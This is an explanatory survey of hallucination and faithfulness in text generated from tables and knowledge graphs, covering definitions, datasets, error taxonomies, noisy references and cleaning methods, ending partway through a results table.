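# Faithfulness and hallucination in text generated from tables and knowledge graphs, and the contrastive methods used to reduce it

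## Generating text from tables and knowledge graphs

Data-to-text generation is the automatic production of prose from structured data, such as a table of match statistics, a set of weather readings or a knowledge graph. The output is a sentence or a longer text that someone can read without consulting the data. Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan (2024), in *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation*, limit the term to input that is not ordinary language, which excludes machine translation and document summarisation. The two main forms are table-to-text and graph-to-text generation.

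Weather services, sports desks, hospitals and financial firms all have uses for systems that turn data into text. According to Sharma and colleagues, Bloomberg News produces a third of its content with Cyborg, an in-house program that turns financial reports into articles within seconds. In some of these settings, a single wrong word can do harm. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary written from a patient information form, where invented content could put the patient at risk.

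A small medical record of this kind appears in a paper on training models to stay with their input, by Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*:

| Age | Sex | Symptoms | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Male | Persistent cough | Pneumonia | Antibiotics |

A correct output is "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given antibiotics." A system might instead end the sentence with "amoxicillin". Doctors often prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, so this version is plausible and may be true of this patient, but the record doesn't support it because it never names the drug.

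### Tables, cells and triples

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines each Wikipedia table in its dataset as a set of cells. Each cell has a text value, a row and column position, a label showing whether it is a header, and the number of rows and columns it spans. Much of a cell's meaning comes from its header. For example, "45" is an age only because it is under "Age". Titles matter too, because a table of a runner's race results often omits the runner's name, which is in the page title instead.

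A highlighted cell is one that an annotator has marked for the sentence to cover. One ToTTo table lists the international competitions of the sprinter Gabriele Becker. The annotator highlighted the cells about the 1995 World Championships, and the matching sentence reports that Becker competed there individually and in the relay. The median table in the dataset has 87 cells, three of them highlighted.

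A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, write it as $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is a set of entities and $E$ the relations that connect them. A single connection is a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Apollo 12, operator, NASA). The patient record becomes five triples:

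- (patient, age, 45)
- (patient, sex, male)
- (patient, symptom, persistent cough)
- (patient, diagnosis, pneumonia)
- (patient, treatment, antibiotics)

The table row has no cell for the patient, so the graph needs an extra node, "patient", to connect the facts. Otherwise the two forms contain the same information. A graph can also grow in ways that a row can't. For example, another triple could link "pneumonia" to the bacterium that caused it.

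### Choosing content and wording it

Before neural networks, engineers built these systems as a chain of separate decisions. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) describes the usual three stages: content planning picks the facts, sentence planning distributes them over sentences, and surface realisation produces the words. Even the one-line patient summary requires some content planning, since the correct sentence drops the word "persistent", which would be a bad choice if the reader were a specialist in chronic cough.

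Datasets differ in how much they let the system choose what to include. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) presents WebNLG as a task of mapping sets of triples to text, in which the content is fixed and the system has to express all of it. For the restaurant descriptions in E2E, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, let crowd workers skip any attribute that seemed unimportant. When they checked 50 pairs by hand, 22% of the descriptions had left something out. WikiBio pairs a whole Wikipedia infobox with the first sentence of the biography, without marking which fields belong in it.

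Parikh and colleagues argue that letting a system choose what to say makes the task subjective and hard to score, while fixing all the content in advance removes much of the difficulty. As a compromise, they highlight the table cells that the text should describe. The choice of task also affects what counts as an error, because a missing fact is an error only if the text was supposed to include it.

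### From record to sentence

Most current systems take in a table or graph as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Converting the data into this string is called linearisation. For tables, *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) fits the cells into a template, going from left to right, row by row. The patient record then reads roughly "age is 45, sex is male, symptoms is persistent cough, diagnosis is pneumonia, treatment is antibiotics". For graphs, *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) puts the subject, relation and object of each triple in a fixed order, separated by special delimiter tokens.

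How a table is linearised has a large effect on the result. Parikh and colleagues trained the same model on different linearisations of ToTTo and scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference, the human text paired with the input. The model scored 26.8 with the full table as input and 43.9 with only the highlighted cells, their headers, and the page and section titles. Without the titles, the second score fell to 36.9. However, a model given only three of a table's 87 cells can't count the rows or find the highest value in a column.

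The string then goes into a neural network of one of two kinds. An encoder-decoder has two parts. The encoder turns the input tokens into vectors, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time, drawing on those vectors at each step. A decoder-only model is a single network that treats the data and the text written so far as one long sequence and continues it. In both cases the probability of an output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ given the linearised data $x$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

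$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. At each position the network computes a score $\phi(w)$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_\theta(y_t = w \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp \phi(w)}{\sum_{w'} \exp \phi(w')}$$

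Suppose the text so far is "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given", and the network assigns a probability of 0.55 to "antibiotics", 0.30 to "amoxicillin" and the rest to other tokens. (The numbers are invented.) These probabilities reflect both the word "antibiotics" in the input and the patterns the network learned in training about how sentences on pneumonia tend to continue. The formula has no separate term for whether the data support a token.

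**Training.** The standard way to set $\theta$ is to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the references. For one reference $y$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

and training lowers its total over the dataset by gradient descent. If the reference ends in "antibiotics" and the network gives that token 0.55, the token adds about 0.60 to the loss. At 0.90 it would add about 0.11. During training the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$ always come from the reference, whereas in use they come from the network's own output, mistakes included.

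The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is $P_\theta(w) - 1$ for the reference token and $P_\theta(w)$ for every other token. Each gradient step therefore lowers the scores of the alternatives in proportion only to their current probability, regardless of whether they would make the sentence unfaithful. "Amoxicillin", which would, is treated the same way as "an", which might have begun the harmless "an antibiotic". The loss also uses the reference as its target rather than the data. As Hashem and colleagues point out, a model trained on references with unsupported content learns to produce such content.

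**Decoding.** Once the network is trained, a decoding procedure turns its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial texts and extends all of them. For example, after "due to pneumonia" the network might give 0.6 to "is" and 0.4 to "receives". The most probable continuation of "is" is "given" at 0.5, so that pair has probability 0.30. The most probable continuation of "receives" is "antibiotics" at 0.9, so that pair has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses "is" at the first step and misses the more probable pair, while beam search with $k = 2$ finds it.

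Beam search, however, only finds text to which the network gives a higher probability, so checking the text against the data requires a separate step. In the E2E baseline of Novikova and colleagues, a reranker penalises candidates that leave out attributes of the input after beam search has produced them.

Generating text from left to right causes problems when a sentence involves a calculation. Chen and colleagues use a medal table in which Colombia has three silver medals and Canada has one. In a sentence stating that Colombia won 2 more silver medals than Canada, the number comes before the words that determine it. If the decoder produces "5" instead, no later step corrects it. A wider beam helps only if a candidate with the right number stays in it.

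### The datasets

Nine datasets recur in the research on faithfulness to tables and graphs. Some of their texts come from people who could see the data. For E2E, crowd workers wrote descriptions, partly from pictures instead of text, because pictures led to more natural wording. The ToTTo annotators started from existing Wikipedia sentences and deleted whatever the table didn't support. Two other datasets build on earlier annotation. For *FeTaQA* (Lin, Nan and colleagues, 2021), people wrote questions that ToTTo sentences answer. LogicNLG consists of statements that the tables entail, taken from a fact-checking dataset.

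WikiBio, GenWiki and House pair data with texts that already existed, and these reference texts often contain information that the data do not. House pairs advertisements for homes in Melbourne with graphs of the property and its surroundings. The graphs have 22.8 triples on average, according to *Generating Faithful and Salient Text from Multimodal Data* (2024).

*CoSQL* (Yu et al., 2019) contains recorded conversations in which one person asks about a database and an expert answers with queries in SQL, the standard database language. The generation task is to describe a query and its result so that the user can tell whether the system understood the question.

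| Dataset | Input | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | Infobox about a person, in effect a one-row table | 728,321 pairs | Write the first sentence of the biography |
| WebNLG | 1 to 7 triples from DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia | 27,731 pairs | Express every triple in a short text |
| E2E | 3 to 8 attributes of a restaurant | 51,426 texts for 6,039 inputs | Describe the restaurant; minor attributes are optional |
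| ToTTo | Wikipedia table with titles and highlighted cells | 120,761 training examples; 7,700 each for development and test | Describe the highlighted cells in one sentence |
| LogicNLG | Wikipedia table with its title | 37,015 sentences on 7,392 tables | State something that follows by counting, comparing or arithmetic |
| FeTaQA | Wikipedia table and a question | 10,330 examples | Answer in a full sentence |
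| CoSQL | SQL query and its result | 3,007 dialogues on 200 databases | Describe the query and the result |
| GenWiki | DBpedia graph | About 758,000 pairs in the "fine" version | Write a passage about the entities |
| House | Graph of a house and its surroundings | 53,220 sale records | Write the advertisement |

Published dataset sizes vary slightly between releases. The E2E figures come from *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) and cover the full dataset, while the paper that introduced the dataset gives 50,602 instances. The WebNLG figure comes from the survey by Sharma and colleagues. Later editions of WebNLG added categories and a Russian part.

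### From rules to prompted language models

Systems built on rules and templates insert values from the data, so they have little opportunity to invent any, but they are rigid, and someone has to write new rules for each domain. In the CoSQL experiments, three judges checked 100 outputs per system and found the logic of the query intact in 41% of the template outputs, against 27% for a plain neural encoder-decoder and 35% for one that could copy words from its input. The templates still scored lowest on BLEU, with 9.3 against 14.1 and 15.1 for the neural models. None of these systems was good, and choosing by BLEU alone would have meant picking one of the less accurate ones.

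Neural models still became the dominant approach, largely because they scale to large vocabularies. Earlier collections such as WeatherGov (weather forecasts) had vocabularies of about 350 words, while WikiBio has one of over 400,000. On WikiBio, the neural model of Lebret and colleagues beat a template-based statistical model by nearly 15 BLEU points. It could copy words directly from the infobox, including surnames missing from its fixed vocabulary.

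Priyanka and colleagues trace how methods for generating text from graphs then developed. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, gave way to graph neural networks, whose encoders follow the connections between entities. Researchers then turned to T5 and BART, encoder-decoders already trained on large amounts of general text. They linearised the graph and fine-tuned the model, continuing its cross-entropy training on the pairs of one dataset. Fine-tuned T5 is still a common baseline.

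The most recent methods prompt a large language model with an instruction, the linearised graph and a few solved examples, instead of training it on the dataset. Priyanka and colleagues selected the examples by how closely their graphs resembled the new one. Scores rose as they increased the number of examples from zero to three, then fell when they added more. Early attempts with GPT-3 scored tens of BLEU points below fine-tuned models, but the gap has since shrunk to a few points.

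Prompting also changes the likely source of unsupported words. A prompted model hasn't been fitted to the references in WikiBio or House, so it is less likely to reproduce their particular additions. But it can still add what it learned from general text, such as which antibiotic doctors usually give for pneumonia.

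## What it means for a text to be faithful to its data

A text is faithful to its data if every statement in it follows from the data, whether or not the statements are true. The amoxicillin sentence would therefore be unfaithful to the patient record even if the pharmacy confirmed the prescription.

The logical term for "follows from" is entailment: one statement entails another if the second can't be false while the first is true. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, applies the test in both directions, from input to text and from text to input, and sorts texts by the result. One of the examples is an input that describes a cheap Italian restaurant:

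- "An affordable Italian restaurant" matches the input, since each entails the other.
- "An Italian restaurant" is too weak, because it leaves out the price.
- "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is too strong, because it adds that the food is vegetarian.
- "A veggie restaurant" is independent of the input. Neither entails the other, but both could be true.
- "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input.

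Adding something the input doesn't entail is hallucination, and leaving something out is omission. The amoxicillin sentence does both, since it names a drug that isn't in the record and drops "persistent" from the cough. It is therefore labelled independent of the record, like the veggie restaurant example. Van Deemter points out that "The cat is on the mat" would get the same label. A single label for a whole text can't show how much of it is wrong, so it helps to count individual facts.

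### Counting supported facts

Let $X$ be the facts in the input and $R$ the part of $X$ that the text should express. Let $S(y)$ be the separate statements that the text $y$ makes, and $K$ a stock of general knowledge, such as the meanings of words. With $\models$ for "entails", the measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{s \in S(y) : X, K \models s\}|}{|S(y)|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{r \in R : y, K \models r\}|}{|R|}$$

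$$\text{hallucination rate} = 1 - \text{precision}$$

A text is fully faithful if its precision is 1. Each omission lowers recall.

Duong and colleagues give three sentences about the patient. Each makes five statements, about age, sex, symptom, diagnosis and treatment. If the summary should cover the whole record, $R$ contains all five triples.

| Sentence | Supported statements | Precision | Hallucination rate | Recall |
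|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given antibiotics." | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given amoxicillin." | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "21 y.o. female with a headache due to a migraine is given antibiotics." | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The antibiotics sentence has a recall of 0.8 because "a cough" doesn't entail "persistent cough". The amoxicillin sentence has the same recall because amoxicillin is an antibiotic, so the sentence still entails the treatment entry in the record. A check for missing facts would find no difference between the two. Precision, in contrast, doesn't detect omissions. "The patient is 45" has a precision of 1.0 even though it leaves out four of the five facts.

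### Contradictions and additions

Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic one is something the input neither supports nor contradicts. One of their examples is a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A report that gives the team's record as 18-4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the report adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination, because the table has no data on recent form.

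In the migraine sentence, "21" and "female" are intrinsic hallucinations because the record gives a different age and sex. The headache and the migraine are harder to classify. Someone with a cough and pneumonia can also have a headache, so these statements contradict the record only if we assume that it lists every symptom and diagnosis (a closed-world assumption). Anyone who sorts errors into intrinsic and extrinsic has to decide whether to assume this, and the decision can move many errors from one type to the other. "Amoxicillin" is extrinsic either way because it is compatible with "antibiotics".

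Papers also define these terms differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as both inconsistent with the training data and impossible to verify from the input. Under that definition, the amoxicillin sentence would be neither intrinsic nor extrinsic, since a model's training data probably contain many cases of pneumonia treated with amoxicillin. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the output only with the assertions in the input.

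### Faithfulness and factuality

Factuality is agreement with the real world. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers have used the word to mean agreement with the input, which makes it a synonym for faithfulness. It is more useful to distinguish factuality from faithfulness, because a text can have either one without the other.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with the amoxicillin sentence, which they label factual but unfaithful. The sentence is unfaithful, but the example doesn't establish that it is factual, because what doctors usually prescribe doesn't show what this patient received. Someone with a penicillin allergy, for instance, would have needed another drug.

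In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) report a case that shows the difference between factuality and faithfulness. As part of an experiment with false inputs, they gave models a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. Its output was factual but unfaithful, because a faithful sentence would have repeated the false date.

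A correct date still counts as an error if it contradicts the data. A system that silently corrects its input hides the fact that the input is wrong, and sometimes the system itself will be mistaken. If a hospital's software changed a patient's age to something more typical of the diagnosis, the staff would have no way of noticing. Faithfulness measures how well the text conveys the data, so someone still has to check that the data is correct.

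### Cases that test the definition

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) uses table-to-text generation as its setting because violations of faithfulness there are "unambiguous and objectively verifiable". A wrong age or score fits that description, but other cases require deciding what counts as part of the input, or how much a reader may infer from it.

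Some faithful statements don't appear in any cell of the table but can be derived from it. For example, Colombia's lead of two silver medals over Canada follows by subtraction. Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) point out in *R2D2* that LogicNLG accepts anything the whole table entails. Such conclusions can even be easier to check than ordinary prose. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) describes translating each one into a short Python function and running it on the table. Faithfulness also depends on what counts as the input. If a model sees only a few highlighted cells, it is guessing when it states that Colombia won the most silver medals, even if the statement is correct.

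FeTaQA raises a different problem, because its input includes a question. Nan and colleagues count an answer as unfaithful if it accurately reports the wrong facts from the table. One of their tables lists Assyrian kings, and the question asks whom Sargon succeeded and who came after him. A sentence about the length of Sargon's reign could be correct, and so faithful by the entailment definition, but still not answer the question. It seems better to record this as an error of selection, since the system has invented nothing and the remedy is probably different. But if the system replies only "Erishum I" when asked who came after Sargon, it is in effect claiming that Erishum I did, which the table contradicts.

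The same table shows why checking names isn't enough. It lists Sargon as the son of Ikunum. The sentence "Ikunum was the son of Sargon" contains only names from the table but reverses the relation between them. Ji and colleagues describe a measure of hallucination that counts the entities in a text with no match in the input, and this sentence would score zero. Fact-level precision catches the error because it checks each triple as a whole. Kochelka and colleagues classify reversed relations separately from wrong entities and from wrong relations between correct entities.

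Whether a rounded number is faithful to the data depends on how readers interpret it. Nearly all readers of a weather forecast take "11 degrees" to mean the nearest degree, so it is a faithful report of 10.71°C. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, told the people marking errors in forecasts to accept both 10.71°C and 11°C. This convention doesn't apply in every field, since a drug dose, for example, might need all its decimal places.

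Researchers disagree more about evaluative words. Kasner and colleagues told annotators to ignore subjective statements such as "a lightweight smartphone", because the standard for "lightweight" depends on the context. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) gives an example in which calling a television actor "popular" is an error, because the data don't mention popularity. Both decisions are defensible, since a phone's weight may be in the data while an actor's popularity is not. But the distinction is fine, and two groups that draw it differently will report different error rates for the same system.

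Van Deemter describes a third approach, from a pilot study of advertisements. The annotators accepted phrases such as "amazing atmosphere" because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that this means judging whether a statement is likely to be true rather than whether it follows from the input.

Inference from common knowledge is the hardest case, since a text with no inference would be close to a copy of the table. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, leaves open how to treat statements that are likely but not guaranteed. A reader's comment under the post suggests a medical example. If the input mentions type 1 diabetes, a text may add that the patient depends on insulin, but the same addition is a hallucination for type 2 diabetes, because only some of these patients need insulin.

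The example suggests that $K$ should include facts that hold in every case, such as "amoxicillin is an antibiotic", but not tendencies, such as "pneumonia patients usually get amoxicillin". Song and colleagues apply a similar standard when they treat "Indian" as unsupported for an actor called Aditi Bhagwat. The name makes the nationality likely, but their data don't contain it.

Applied strictly, the rule also counts against the sentence that Duong and colleagues present as faithful, which says the patient has a cough *due to* pneumonia. The record lists a symptom and a diagnosis but no link between them, and a persistent cough can have other causes. If "due to" counts as a sixth statement, the precision of the antibiotics sentence falls from 1.0 to 0.83 and that of the amoxicillin sentence from 0.8 to 0.67. Most readers would probably accept "due to", since listing a cough next to pneumonia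 suggests that one explains the other. The score therefore depends on how finely someone divides the text into statements and how they read the table's layout.

### Whether true additions are errors

Suppose the input is the triple (Apollo 12, operator, NASA), and the system writes that Apollo 12 was a NASA mission that landed on the Moon in 1969. The landing and its date are true and might be useful to a reader, but they are hallucinations under the entailment definition because they aren't in the input.

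The argument for allowing such additions is that they can make a text more informative, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* also treats them as acceptable, and sometimes necessary, in open-ended dialogue, provided they introduce no false facts. Reiter objects more broadly to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably do little harm. A system that produces more hallucinations may therefore be better if fewer of them are harmful.

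One argument for strictness is that readers can't see which parts of a text came from the data. A nurse who reads "amoxicillin" in a summary of a patient record will assume the record contains it. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats extrinsic hallucinations with caution because nobody can verify them from the input, and that tolerance for them is very low in data-to-text generation. Strictness is also more practical, because an annotator can test entailment with only the data and the text, but may need an encyclopedia or, in the nurse's case, the pharmacy's files to test truth.

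Much of the disagreement is about who can check the added fact. Anyone can look up when Apollo 12 landed, but a reader of the summary can't look up what one patient was prescribed. This favours defining faithfulness strictly and judging severity separately. The landing date and the amoxicillin would then both count as unsupported, but only the amoxicillin would count as serious. A developer can still allow background facts in some applications, and the strict count would show how many there are, whereas a lenient count would leave them out.

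### How annotation schemes draw the line

When people mark errors in generated text, they usually work with a short list of categories. Song and colleagues use four: incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading, and other. Kasner and colleagues use "contradictory" for the first, and separate incoherent and repetitive text from "other". Contradictory facts correspond to intrinsic hallucinations and uncheckable ones to extrinsic hallucinations. Applied to the patient record, the categories work roughly like this:

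| In the text | Relation to the record | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "21 y.o." | Contradicts it | Incorrect |
| "amoxicillin" | Neither follows from it nor contradicts it | Not checkable |
| "used to have pneumonia" | Suggests a recovery that the record doesn't mention | Misleading |
| No mention of the diagnosis | Leaves out a fact | None |

Both schemes are strict about additions, which count as "not checkable" even if they are true. Neither has a category for omissions. Song and colleagues state that omissions are not errors, and Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on marking passages handles omissions badly, because there is no passage to mark. A system may therefore have a low error count only because it writes very little. Song and colleagues checked for this by measuring coverage separately.

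The "misleading" category goes beyond the entailment definition because a statement can follow from the data and still give readers a false belief. Reiter cites a basketball report that credits Marc Gasol with leading the Grizzlies in scoring and then adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. Thomas did score them, but for the other team. Reiter argues that anything that leads readers to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. On this view, an omission can also be a hallucination. In van Deemter's example, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, so listeners will conclude that none is coming.

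This is a persuasive account of what harms readers, but annotators struggle to apply it consistently. Three researchers on Song and colleagues' project independently marked errors in 240 texts. The team compared their error counts for each text using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.55 for incorrect facts, 0.53 for uncheckable ones and 0.03 for misleading ones. Averaging the counts for each system raised alpha to 0.81 for incorrect facts, but agreement on misleading statements was still no better than chance, at -0.07. The count of misleading statements therefore depends mostly on who did the marking, so it makes sense to report it separately from the other errors.

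## Where hallucinated content comes from

Hallucination in data-to-text generation has three main explanations. The training references may contain facts that are missing from the data. The model may misread its input or make mistakes as it writes. Or it may draw on facts from its pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. "Amoxicillin" could come from references that name drugs when the records don't, or from medical text in the pretraining data. A wrong age is more likely to be a misreading. The remedies differ because cleaning a dataset won't help a model that mixes up two rows of a table.

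### References that say more than the data

The WikiBio infobox of the cyclist Kian Emadi lists his discipline, role and teams, but not his birthday or nationality. The reference text still describes him as British and born on 29 July 1992. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti et al., 2021) uses this pair to illustrate reference divergence, in which the reference contains information that is missing from the paired data. A model can't work out the birthday from the infobox, but the cross-entropy loss still falls when the model gives the right date a higher probability.

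The gradient of the loss shows where this leads. Take all the training examples that look the same to the model up to some point in the text, and let $q(w)$ be the share of their references that continue with token $w$. Averaging the earlier derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $w$ over these examples gives

$$q(w)\,\bigl(P_\theta(w) - 1\bigr) + \bigl(1 - q(w)\bigr)\,P_\theta(w) = P_\theta(w) - q(w)$$

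which is zero only when $P_\theta(w) = q(w)$. If 30% of the references for pneumonia patients on antibiotics say "amoxicillin", training pushes the probability of "amoxicillin" towards 0.30. A lower probability would increase the loss, so longer training or a better optimiser won't remove the error.

Real datasets contain few identical records, and a model probably learns broader patterns from them, for example, that a biography opens with a nationality and an occupation. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs*, cite a model that was given only Neff Maiava's dates of birth and death and called him an Albanian actor, when he was an American Samoan wrestler.

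### How much noise the datasets contain

When datasets are built by automatically pairing existing text with data, the text often diverges from the data. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of the references in WikiBio contain information that is not in the table.

The usual way to pair text with a knowledge graph is to search the text for entities that also appear in the graph. For *EventNarrative*, Colas, Sadeghian and colleagues (2021) kept only sentences that mentioned at least two entities from the corresponding graph. This removes unrelated sentences, but a sentence with two matching entities can still contain facts that aren't in the graph. Shi and colleagues built GraphNarrative by matching Wikipedia sentences to Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. They point out that better matching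 can't fully solve the problem, because knowledge graphs are incomplete and some facts in a sentence will have no triple to match.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis...*, looked for two kinds of noise in datasets that pair triples with text. Triples that the text doesn't use can teach a model to omit facts, and text that can't be guessed from the triples can teach it to hallucinate. Five people marked both kinds in 30 pairs from each of several datasets, and GPT-4o did the same for 1,000 pairs per dataset. GenWiki had the highest share of unused triples, while WebNLG, whose texts people wrote for the graphs, had little noise of either kind.

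The table includes figures that Priyanka and colleagues collected from earlier work. TEKGEN pairs Wikipedia sentences with triples from Wikidata.

| Dataset | Noise in the pairs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 62% of references have extra information | Dhingra and colleagues |
| GenWiki | 65.1% of the text is unguessable; 58.1% of triples are unused | Priyanka and colleagues |
| TEKGEN | 0.84 extra entities and 0.92 extra relations per pair | Priyanka and colleagues |
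| EventNarrative | 0.69 extra entities and 0.70 extra relations per pair | Priyanka and colleagues |
| GraphNarrative | 1.163 extra entities and 1.340 extra relations per pair | Shi and colleagues |

These numbers are only a rough guide to which datasets are noisier. For GraphNarrative, Priyanka and colleagues quote 0.62 entities and 0.74 relations, about half the figures Shi and colleagues got from three annotators' counts on 100 pairs. This gap within one dataset is larger than the differences between TEKGEN and EventNarrative.

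### What happens when the references are cleaned

Shi and colleagues observe that models trained on TEKGEN often hallucinate, while models trained on WebNLG rarely do. Because the two datasets also differ in size, topics and style, the researchers ran a more direct test by training the same model on original and on cleaned references.

Sentence trimming, the method used to clean GraphNarrative's references, first parses a sentence into a tree of grammatical dependencies. For each triple, it finds the shortest path in the tree between the triple's two entities. It then keeps everything from the leftmost to the rightmost word on any of these paths. For example, one sentence describes the program FlyBack as based on Git and modelled on Apple's Time Machine. The graph doesn't mention Time Machine, so the algorithm cuts the sentence after "Git". Trimming reduced the noise to 0.306 extra entities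 and 0.453 extra relations per graph-text pair.

The effect on the model was large. Three people checked the outputs of T5-large for 100 test graphs, without knowing which version of the references had trained it:

| Per output | Original references | Trimmed references |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated entities | 1.643 | 0.260 |
| Hallucinated relations | 1.363 | 0.300 |
| Missed relations | 0.240 | 0.370 |
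| Grammar score (out of 5) | 4.613 | 4.356 |

Given only the triple that Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, the model trained on original references added that he was 79. The model trained on trimmed references wrote "Arthur Morry died in Brisbane." Some of the improvement may come from length, since a model trained on shorter references writes less and has fewer chances to add anything. Still, this is good evidence that divergence causes hallucination, because the graphs and the model stayed the same. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (ul Islam, Škrjanec et al., 2023) reports a similar result for descriptions of charts. After the training texts were cleaned using a model that tests for entailment, human evaluators found significantly fewer hallucinations.

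However, unfaithful references don't always do harm. *uFACT* (Anders, Coca and Byrne, 2022) trained T5-base for use on WebNLG and added examples from two other datasets, WikiInfo2Text (Wikipedia infoboxes) and ViGGO (dialogue about video games). Each dataset had an unfiltered version and a smaller one filtered for faithful references. The scores below are for PARENT, which compares the output with both the reference and the data.

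| WebNLG references | Added data | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 33.32 |
| Filtered | None | 43.62 |
| Filtered | WikiInfo2Text, filtered | 45.32 |
| Filtered | WikiInfo2Text, unfiltered | 46.49 |
| Unfiltered | Both datasets, filtered | 37.54 |

Adding unfiltered examples from another dataset helped slightly more than adding filtered ones, perhaps because there were more of them. But clean data from other datasets did not make up for unfiltered references in WebNLG itself. One possible reason is that every input began with a tag naming its dataset. The probabilities in the loss are conditional on the input, so a model can learn to add facts after one tag and not after another. When Anders and colleagues removed the tags, this version of PARENT fell from 46.02 to 43.63 for the mixture with both unfiltered datasets. Another version of the metric rose slightly, so the explanation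 remains uncertain.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm WebNLG's own noise does. Other researchers consider WebNLG clean, and the T5-large that Priyanka and colleagues fine-tuned on it scored 58.6 BLEU, compared with 18.9 for the model that Anders and colleagues trained on unfiltered WebNLG. Anders and colleagues used a smaller T5 and trained it for a single epoch (one pass through the data), so noise is probably not the only reason for the low score.

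### Treating divergence word by word

Filtering removes whole examples, even though most of them are only partly wrong. The reference for Kian Emadi, for example, is right about his name and sport. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore proposed labeling individual words instead, so the model could learn from the supported parts of each reference.

Their method scores every noun, adjective and number by how well it matches the table. A word that appears in the table scores 1. Any other word gets a score that rises with how often it occurs alongside the table's entries in the rest of the dataset. The method then averages the scores within each statement, a stretch of text that expresses one idea, and labels a word as supported if its average $s_t$ is above 0.4. The labels agreed with human ones for 87.5% of words, compared with 46.9% for an earlier method, but the method caught only 59.8% of the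 hallucinated words.

Scoring by co-occurrence would have the most trouble catching unsupported details that are usually true. In the patient record example, the method could label "amoxicillin" as supported because, in a medical dataset, it would often occur alongside "antibiotics" in the treatment field.

The labels control a decoder with three branches, each a small recurrent network, for content, hallucination and fluency. At each position $t$, the decoder combines the branches' internal states $d_t^f$ into a weighted sum:

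$$d_t = \sum_{f=1}^{3} \omega_t^f \, d_t^f$$

During training, the fluency branch always has a weight of 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to the content branch if the next word is supported and to the hallucination branch if it isn't. In the reference "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", for example, the table doesn't support "Italian", so the hallucination branch learns that word and the content branch learns the rest. When the model generates text, the user sets the weights. Rebuffel and colleagues chose 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

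They tested the method on WikiBio, where human judges also rated whether each sentence was entirely factual, by which they meant supported by the table:

| Text | Hallucinated words | BLEU | Entirely factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.82% | – | 32.0% |
| Standard encoder-decoder | 4.20% | 41.77 | – |
| The same, trained with flagged words deleted | 0.74% | 34.66 | 86.1% |
| Hierarchical encoder-decoder | 10.10% | 45.14 | 55.0% |
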